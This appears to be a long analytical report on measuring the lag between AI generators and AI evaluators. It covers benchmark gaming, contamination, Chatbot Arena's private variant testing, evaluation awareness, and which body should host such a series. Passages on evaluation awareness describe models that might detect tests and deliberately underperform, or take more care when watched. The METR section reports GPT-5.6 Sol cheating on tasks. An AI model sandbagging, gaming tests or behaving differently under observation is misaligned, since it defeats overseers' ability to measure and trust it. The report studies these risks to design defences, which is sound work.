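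Developers already compete to have the strongest generator, so generators' scores may be too high even if nobody cares about the lag.

Inflating a score distorts the series more easily than understating one. The series dates each level by the first system to reach it, so one inflated score can set a date too early, and honest results from everyone else won't correct it. Understating generators' scores works only if every developer near the frontier does it. If one company deliberately makes its model score badly, a rival's model will probably set the date a few months later, unless the company has a long lead.

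### A few points can be worth months

The most direct method is to train an evaluator on the test items. If it only has to accept or reject each piece of work, the answer key for 400 submissions is 400 yes-or-no verdicts, which a model can easily memorise. Partial exposure also helps. In the experiment on outdated AI judges, the largest judge gained about ten points from having seen the questions before. In the small code series costed above, a gain of that size could hide more than four months of lag if generators double every four months.

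A participant can also choose favourable tests, which is one way to reduce DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag from CAISI's figure of eight months to two. A tester can make a generator look weaker than it is by giving it poor software, a small budget or too few attempts. UK AISI gained nearly ten points on a development set by improving its scaffold for two weeks, so a tester who skipped that work would get a lower score. Intent would be hard to prove, because a tester short of time would do the same.

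Participants could also submit many variants and publish the best result. Suppose a company enters ten variants of an evaluator in a test with 100 submissions, and each is truly 76% accurate. Chance typically moves each score by about four points in either direction. If the variants' errors were independent, the best score would average about 83%, which passes an 80% standard. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from picking the best, but with a correlation of 0.56 between their scores the best would still average just over 80%. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

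Luck affects records even if nobody games them. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the 79.2% score shared by the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in that test's record in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. A lag series consists entirely of records. If 50 generators and only ten evaluators entered, the generators would have more chances of a lucky result, and the lag would tend to look too long.

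### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of testing many variants comes from Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on about two million of the site's head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that companies could test several unreleased variants at once, see the scores privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten on the site between January and March, and academic labs had none.

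Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They tried the method with two of these models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single entry would.

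Private testing also gives companies more of the questions that Arena's users ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions. The win rate against a rival model was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, so the gain was specific to Arena-style questions.

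### The operator's reply and the new rules

Arena disputed much of this. It said any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. In its own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by only about 11 points, and the gain shrank as new votes arrived.

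The disagreement is partly about what counts as a distortion. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes choosing a better variant from choosing a lucky score, and argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model. That is reasonable, and the 50-point simulation does mix the two kinds of choice. But a variant can also be better only at winning votes. In April 2025 Arena acknowledged, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version customised for human preference. Arena then added Meta's public release. New votes would correct a lucky score but not the difference between the customised model and the one people could download.

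Arena also objected that the training experiment is weak evidence about live voting, because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge. A lag series would probably also use fixed items and AI judges, so the experiment is more relevant to it than to the Arena. Arena separately criticised the paper for putting open models' share of the data at 8.8%, against Arena's own figure of 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), which together make 38.6%.

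LMArena changed some of its rules in 2025. In June, according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it began recording retired models in a public list. Singh, Nan and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, while only 47 were officially retired. In September, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to filter out users with abnormal voting patterns and to mark some scores as "preliminary". Any model that a company tested anonymously before release gets this mark until enough new votes arrive. Arena had originally proposed it only for cases with more than ten variants.

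Arena has not adopted the paper's two strongest recommendations, which were to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time. Its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test multiple variants and receive the results privately. However, a company that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Testing of a public model also can't be stopped once it begins.

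### Public and private tests give different lags

If developers train on public tests, followers may look closer to the leaders than they are. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found a pattern like this. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each score threshold, with thresholds usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

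The comparison doesn't show that gaming caused the difference, because the two groups contain different tests. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests were private, so the difference may arise because open-weight models are worse at reasoning. Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to protect private items, and a faulty set-up there would lower the scores. Some of the private tests also weren't fully private. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, which could have helped closed models and made the lag look longer. Finally, an AI model did the first screening of the roughly 110 data points, although the researchers reviewed its choices and overruled some.

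A better design would change only whether the items are public. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a matched control, a set of unreleased tasks with the same difficulty as the public ones. It cites a study of 20 models in which some public scores were up to 16 points higher than scores on matched questions. Difficulty has to match closely for this to work. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models scored 68.3% on the 30 public items and 72.0% on the 112 held-out ones. The models may not have trained on the public items, or those items may have been harder and training may have hidden part of the difference.

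Other tests with a public and a private part give mixed results. In *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, the two parts ranked 47 model configurations almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half, and open-source models only 3.8 points higher. This is the opposite of what we would expect if developers of open-source models relied most on public tests. *MCP-Atlas* treats these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination, because it compares few models.

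A lag series therefore shouldn't double every lag from a public test. It could include matched public and private items and publish a lag for each. A growing difference between the two lags would be a warning.

### When models recognise a test

Secret items don't help if a model can tell that it is taking a test and behaves differently as a result. *Evaluation awareness* is the ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use.

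Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the work served a practical purpose or was meant to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

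The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest in its family. OpenAI's score rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's rose more, but that rise also reflects a change from a small model to a large one.

These scores are sensitive to the method. In a separate experiment with six models, which model produced a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use. A set of questions chosen for one model could also understate another's ability by up to 0.08. Small differences between models therefore mean little unless the researchers control for both the source of the transcripts and the choice of questions.

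Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model notices a test without being asked or acts on what it notices. The results also depend on the models having answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

In a lag series, most of the worrying cases would make the lag look too short. A generator that recognised a test and deliberately underperformed would seem to reach a level later than it did. An evaluator would seem to reach a level sooner than it did if it took more care in tests than in everyday reviews. Human reviewers may also take more care when they know that someone is checking them.

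The publisher could compare the main test with a blind one. With a company's agreement, it could add changes with known faults to the normal review queue, stop them before they reached customers, and see how many the reviewers caught. A much lower catch rate than in the main test would suggest that the published lag was too short. The publisher could also report how easily models recognise its test items, as Li and colleagues recommend for safety tests.

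### Which defences work against which attacks

Held-out items make it harder to train on the test, but they don't remove the effect of luck on scores. Xu and colleagues point out that the bias they describe comes from having a limited number of tasks, so it also affects private tests. Holding items out can even increase the role of luck, because a score based on fewer items is noisier. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates how developers respond to benchmarks, the noise grows in proportion to one over the square root of the share held out. If the small series scored evaluators on only 25 of its 100 submissions at each level, the margin of error would double from eight points to 16. Items also can't be kept fully secret when testing a closed model, because the publisher must send them to the developer's servers.

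Fixing the suite in advance prevents participants from picking favourable tests after they have seen the results. The publisher has to fix the pass mark in advance too. The plan for *AusClinBench* set a pass mark of 90% before anyone had run a model, but its developers raised it to 95% after seeing results. They disclosed the change, so readers can apply either one. In a lag series, the publisher should report the lag under the original pass mark as well as any new one. Fixing the suite doesn't stop developers from training for the kind of work it contains.

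Submission limits reduce the effect of luck but don't eliminate it. If the variants are equally good, luck raises the best score of 27 about 2.4 times as much as the best of three. Another approach is the Ladder, a scoring rule that *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites from earlier work on machine-learning competitions. It updates a participant's published score only when a new entry beats the old one by a clear margin, so the participant learns little from repeated small changes. The same paper proves that, under some ranking rules, working out the best set of benchmarks to train for is computationally hard in the worst case. That offers little protection against a rich developer, which could train for all of them.

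Full disclosure of runs is meant to expose private selection. Outsiders need the result on each item, not just the total, to check for luck or unusual patterns. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) had to leave out ten SWE-bench submissions because those submissions recorded only the number of problems solved. A company can also leave runs out of its report. Yang and Chen suggest asking for the number of candidates and a record of how the company chose them, but note that a declared number doesn't prove the company followed the procedure. Disclosure is more reliable if only the publisher can run the test, because the publisher's log then includes every official attempt.

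Rotating items limits the damage from a leak if the new items are really new. Even on the Arena, where users write the questions, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month. Rotation also conflicts with the need to keep items until evaluators catch up, and every replacement adds linking error. The publisher could replace perhaps a quarter of the items each year and compare each evaluator's scores on old and new ones. An evaluator that did unusually well on the old items might have seen them.

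Independent reruns can catch false reports, special versions and favourable settings. Given what happened with Llama 4, the outside tester should use the version of the evaluator that customers can get. But a rerun on the same items keeps much of the original luck, because an evaluator that happened to suit those items will suit them again. Before recording that evaluators have reached a new level, the publisher could test the apparent record-setter on items that played no part in choosing it. That would remove the advantage of picking a lucky variant, though a small test would still be noisy.

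### Secret items and public checks

Secrecy protects the items, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are fair, whether the verdicts are right, and whether the host has dropped an awkward result without saying so. Errors in an answer key can last for a long time when few people are allowed to see it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, uses "private evaluator" for any organisation that hides part of its evaluation process, which includes the Arena despite its public votes.

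The publisher of a series can also become less open over time. LMArena promised in its policy that from July 2025 it would share all the votes behind the leaderboard, so that others could reproduce it. Under its current rules, it releases a fraction of its data.

A publisher could reduce the conflict by releasing items late. Before testing, it would publish a *hash* of the items and verdicts, which is a short code computed from the files. Changing the files would change the code. After retiring the items, it would release the files with the result of every run, and outsiders could recompute the hash to confirm that the files were the originals. Until then, a few independent auditors could inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement.

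If the tasks are released late, the public still has to wait a long time to check the published lag. In the worked example, the 64-hour tasks would have to stay secret for at least ten months after generators first reached that level, and policymakers might act on the lag before the public could check it.

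## Who should host the series

The series depends on its *host*, the body that runs, funds, revises and publishes it, to release awkward results and keep the staff employed for ten years. A hash can show that the publisher didn't swap its test items, but it can't ensure either of those things.

The host needs access to current models, and preferably to unreleased ones, as well as experts who can write tasks and review work. It needs funding that lasts for years, because evaluators reach each level after generators do. It should not depend on the companies it measures. People who disagree about AI policy also need to trust it, since otherwise each side will cite its own estimate of the lag between generation and evaluation.

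No existing body has all of these:

| Host | Model access | Experts | Money | Main threat to independence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Everything of its own, little of its rivals' | Many | Ample | It would be grading itself |
| METR | Public models, and some unreleased ones by agreement | Skilled but overstretched | Donations | Companies set the terms of access |
| Epoch AI | Mostly public models | Staff and paid contributors | Mostly one funder | Paid work for developers |
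| A university | Mostly public models | Many, with other duties | Grants and sponsors | Sponsors, or a spin-off company |
| A government body | Public models, and some unreleased ones by agreement | Varies by country | Public budget | Ministers and national interest |

### A developer

Anthropic or OpenAI could start a series soonest because each has unreleased generators, the evaluators it uses on them, and records of which defects its reviewers missed. But rivals are unlikely to hand over their unreleased models, so the series would probably cover only one company.

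The larger problem is that readers can't check the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff use models. METR thought the survey showed little about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Much of the other evidence came from internal test suites and monitoring that were not public, though METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic.

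Developers are better suited to supplying data for the series than to hosting it. An outsider can then draw the conclusions, as METR did in its published assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026.

### METR and the terms of access

METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations, including a grant through The Audacious Project (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024), along with support from UK AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. An earlier rule, described by METR's founder and chief executive, Barnes, allowed some of these employees to donate as long as such donations stayed below half of METR's funding.

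The companies do give METR a significant number of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model. But running the models took only $18,000 of the $274,000 budget for the small code series costed earlier, so the host of a lag series could pay the normal price for tokens.

Access to unreleased models is harder to replace. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a second version of the model called "railfree". In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR understood the approval as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

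The same evaluation shows how much can depend on a host's judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of growth at METR's doubling time of 131 days. METR published all three figures, said which one followed its usual rule, and said none of them was robust. A host under pressure could have published only the figure that suited it.

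METR's other weakness is limited capacity. Haggstrom (2026), in *The situation we are in*, quotes Barnes as saying that METR and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced". She says they struggle to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request. Secrecy further limits which staff can help. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. If such a model set a new record in a lag series, few colleagues could check the result.

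Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally charges its client companies a market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and recuses staff who have a financial interest in the company. Fees could make a host's income steadier, and auditors in other industries also work for the firms they audit. But the host of a public series has to keep publishing results year after year, even when its customers dislike them, so METR's rule against taking company money suits it better.

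### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022. About 96% of that money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy. The latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, should keep Epoch AI going for some time, but losing this one funder could seriously damage the organization.

Epoch AI also does paid work, and its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, whose models the Capabilities Index ranks, funded the paper behind the index, and some of its safety researchers helped write the paper. However, Epoch AI has full rights over the index, and the public code is a reasonable safeguard because outsiders can test whether the method favours Google's models. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. The host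 of a lag series should avoid such investments, because reporting an alarming lag could lower their value.

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of what can go wrong. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems for this benchmark and had access to the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, with a record FrontierMath score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know an AI company was paying for them.

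The arrangement drew strong criticism in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI told critics that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to be open about it, the news site The Decoder reported. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. That promise was hard to check. Even a developer that honors such a promise can use the answers to test many experimental versions of a model and keep whatever raises the score.

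Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. Epoch was also finishing a held-out set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* objected that this still ruled out a test on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. Romer was right, because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the solutions only makes getting them slower and more expensive.

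Epoch AI's later practice was better. It disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, and it held out 20 of them (40%), compared with a sixth of the original 300. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states OpenAI's role alongside the benchmark's description. But OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Under the original terms, Epoch AI can't show the commissioned problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, could refuse to let an auditor see them. The host of a lag series should own its test items outright.

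### A university

Universities can keep a series going for decades, as the University of Michigan has done with its survey of American consumers since 1946. Universities also have experts in many fields, and tenured staff are hard to dismiss for an unwelcome result. Stanford HAI's AI Index shows that a university can find a large audience for AI data, although the Index mostly compiles other people's measurements.

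University projects still need outside money, which can bring pressures. Until 2013, Thomson Reuters, which distributed the Michigan survey, sold some traders access to the figures two seconds before its other subscribers received them. It suspended the practice during an inquiry by New York's attorney general.

A successful project may also leave the university. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. In 2025 they turned it into a company, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluation services, so the companies whose models it ranks are also potential customers.

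Working with unreleased models would be especially awkward for a university, because students and academics need to publish and developers want as few people as possible to know about these models.

### Government bodies

Government institutes have some of the best access to models. In May 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that its center CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

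This access didn't settle doubts about CAISI's findings on Chinese models. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and critics questioned the result because CAISI is a US agency comparing American products with Chinese ones. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Being a US agency doesn't make CAISI's figure wrong, and DeepSeek has at least as strong an interest in a short lag. CAISI also chose its benchmarks in advance. But outsiders can't check the private benchmarks, so someone who distrusts the US government has little reason to accept the results. UK AISI's similar result for a later Chinese model adds some support, though a Chinese reader may not regard Britain as neutral either.

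CAISI's recent history is a stronger argument against making it the host. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026, three months after taking over. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter that the administration had removed the previous head, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department changed its mind while Burns was still joining. Khanna also cites reports that officials blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments.

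*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A lag series there might well have stopped too, even with its budget intact.

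UK AISI looks more stable. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says its testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body and promises that the trends report will appear regularly. But the same press release cites the 40-fold difference between two models' safeguards as evidence that "huge strides are being made", while the institute's own report was more cautious about that comparison. Ministers are free to praise the work, but the host should publish its figures first.

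### Models that only their developers can use

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. A host without special access can't test models while developers use them only internally. Epoch AI, for example, has no data from its own tests of such models.

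This delay can distort the lag in either direction. If δ_G is the delay before a host can test a new generator and δ_E is the delay for a new evaluator, then:

measured lag = true lag + δ_E − δ_G

If a company keeps a record-setting generator private for six weeks, but the evaluator that eventually catches up is public from its first day, the measured lag between them is six weeks too short. If it keeps both private for six weeks, the delays cancel out. If it keeps only the evaluator private for six weeks, the measured lag is six weeks too long for the company, but correct for a regulator who can't use that evaluator. The host could publish one lag for evaluators available to outsiders and another that includes developers' private ones.

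METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 shows what companies will currently accept. METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), write that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to models and non-public information, and that METR wrote each company a private report. METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, says that some of the models were internal and that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the published report.

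Such a veto would damage a lag series more than a written report, because leaving out one record-setting generator can make the lag look shorter. The contract should let the company remove technical secrets but not the score or the date. The host could keep the result private until the model is released, or for six months if it isn't, and then revise the series.

Under voluntary agreements, companies can refuse those terms or limit what a tester sees. UK AISI found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reports that the institute couldn't verify the final configuration. Laws that require audits might eventually provide access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

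### Pressure inside the World Bank

Romer, who criticized FrontierMath's held-out set, was previously chief economist of the World Bank. He left in January 2018, soon after publicly questioning changes to its *Doing Business* index. The index ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rankings.

The bank suspended the index in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported in September 2021 that staff had changed some of China's data in the 2018 edition after pressure from senior leaders' offices, which raised its rank from 85th to 78th. At the time, the bank was negotiating a capital increase and needed China's support. The firm also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive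 in 2017, disputed the findings about her role. The bank discontinued the index on the day it released the firm's report.

The bank had much of what a host needs, including money, experts, worldwide access and a famous name, and it published its methods. But it needed the support of a government it was ranking, and it sold advice to governments that wanted to reform. Its leaders also had access to the staff before the figures were published. An AI institute that must renew its access agreements with the companies it measures would be open to similar pressure, even if those companies never asked for anything.

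### What statistical offices do differently

National statistical offices have faced this problem for much longer. The United Nations' *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, call for offices to choose methods on professional grounds and to be open about their sources and procedures. The *European Statistics Code of Practice* goes further by giving the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. It also calls for offices to announce release dates in advance and to issue figures separately from political statements.

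The host of a lag series could easily copy these rules. A fixed publication date makes a delay visible, so nobody can quietly hold back a bad result until after an election or a product launch. A named chief statistician with a fixed term, whom the host's director can't overrule, would make it harder to repeat what happened at the World Bank. Published methods help outsiders notice when the host departs from them, if those outsiders can also see the data.

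Written rules don't remove political risk. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report and, without providing evidence, accused her of manipulating the figures. But the dismissal was public, and outsiders could judge the accusation against the bureau's existing methods and staff. When CAISI stopped publishing, no missed release date drew attention to it.

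### Splitting the work among three bodies

Another option is for one body to hold the test items, a second to run the tests and a third to audit the results. No single organisation could then choose favourable items, score them generously and approve its own work. A developer that gave the tester free access would still have no influence over the answer key, which a different body would hold. People who distrust one body might still trust the result because the other two were involved.

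Parts of this arrangement exist. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme in which NIST supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. NIST also lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyse data without handing it over. Such methods might one day allow a private model to be tested on secret questions without either owner seeing the other's material. Britain separates the Office for National Statistics, which produces figures, from a regulator that assesses them, although both belong to the same authority.

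The arrangement works only if the right organisations fill the roles. For FrontierMath, one organisation owned the problems and another ran the tests, but the owner was a company whose models were being tested.

The strongest objection is that three organisations may be less independent than they look. UK AISI helps fund METR. Epoch AI has built a software benchmark for METR and advised the British government department that oversees UK AISI. Schmidt Sciences has supported both METR and Epoch AI. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the paper behind Epoch AI's index, now works at METR. None of these links is improper, and they are hard to avoid in such a small field. But an audit by a close colleague or a grantee won't persuade someone who already distrusts the host.

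Splitting the work also creates practical problems. A developer would have to trust more organisations with an unreleased model, or at least with its results. The item holder would have to give the tester a copy of the tasks, which could leak. The tester is likely to notice a broken task first, but only the item holder could repair it. With three contracts and three sets of staff, a result might arrive after the model is out of date.

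For a small first version, a separate auditor would provide most of the benefit. Having two new experts re-mark a random tenth of the 400 submissions would cost about $8,000, compared with $81,000 for marking them all the first time. The auditor should also see the log of every run and be free to publish its findings without the host's approval.

The most workable host for that version is probably a nonprofit that owns its items, pays for its tokens, takes no company money and has several multi-year grants. METR comes closest, but it would need more staff and much better publication terms for unreleased models. A university in another country could be the auditor, as long as it had no funding from the host or the developers. If governments based rules on the lag, the incentive to interfere would grow, and handing the items to a third body would be worth the extra cost.

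## How a lag series could inform policy

Nobody appears to base decisions on a generator–evaluator lag yet. But UK AISI and Anthropic already use other trend measures to judge risk, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one as a limit on AI development.

### Preparation time for cyber defenders

When a closed model turns out to be good at hacking, its developer can monitor users, ban accounts and improve the safeguards. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

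The institute measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for two released in 2026. It used the shorter lag to support existing advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to improve basic security and adopt AI-enhanced defences. No rule takes effect when the lag reaches a particular length, so an error of a month or two does little harm.

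Although a short lag is bad for these defenders and a short generator–evaluator lag would be good, both lags are useful for planning. If evaluators usually take eight months to catch up, a company that starts giving agents longer tasks today should expect to go about eight months without a reliable evaluator for that work.

Trends can also support the case for preparing laws. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, used the growth of time horizons to argue for preparing rules in advance, such as outside oversight above some scale of development and stronger security above some level of capability. METR calculated that models would handle month-long tasks within five years if the trend continued. By November 2026, models could finish tasks of about a working week. Reaching a month would take two more doublings, or about seven months at the latest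 doubling time of 3.6 months. Officials who planned around the original projection therefore probably allowed far too much time.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The news site SiliconANGLE quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

Anthropic looks for such a change with its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks. It fits a straight line through the scores of its past leading models and checks how far a new model lies above the line. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the company's report on the model's abilities and risks), the line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, less than a month ahead.

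Anthropic also divides the slope after a chosen model by the slope before it. When Mythos Preview was the latest model, this ratio was 1.86 if the new trend started at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it started at Opus 4.6. The same scores could therefore give a ratio just below a threshold of two or far above it. A ratio above two would not show that AI had caused the acceleration, and Anthropic attributed this one to human work. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no capability scale has even units, so part of any change in slope could come from the scale.

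Saturation makes such a threshold harder to apply. By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on the staff survey that METR criticised, which covered only 16 people. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer available on the most important question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the chance was small. METR recommended measures that would give earlier warning, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency.

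By August, the estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

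METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that the model probably didn't meet the threshold.

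These statements can all be true, but they give outsiders little to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A lag series with a threshold would have the same problem whenever its estimate was close to the threshold, so its host should publish the estimate and its uncertainty as well as the verdict.

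### A proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers share a measure of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is *loss*, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a text the model wasn't trained on, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss is better. At a loss of 0.90, the geometric average of these probabilities is about 41%, and at 0.70 it is about 50%.

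*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central idea. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

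Such a limit could arrive quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A drop of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate and takes less than eight months at the new one.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to rely on it as a limit.

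One is that loss misses *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's paper, lists these examples, with scores from Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
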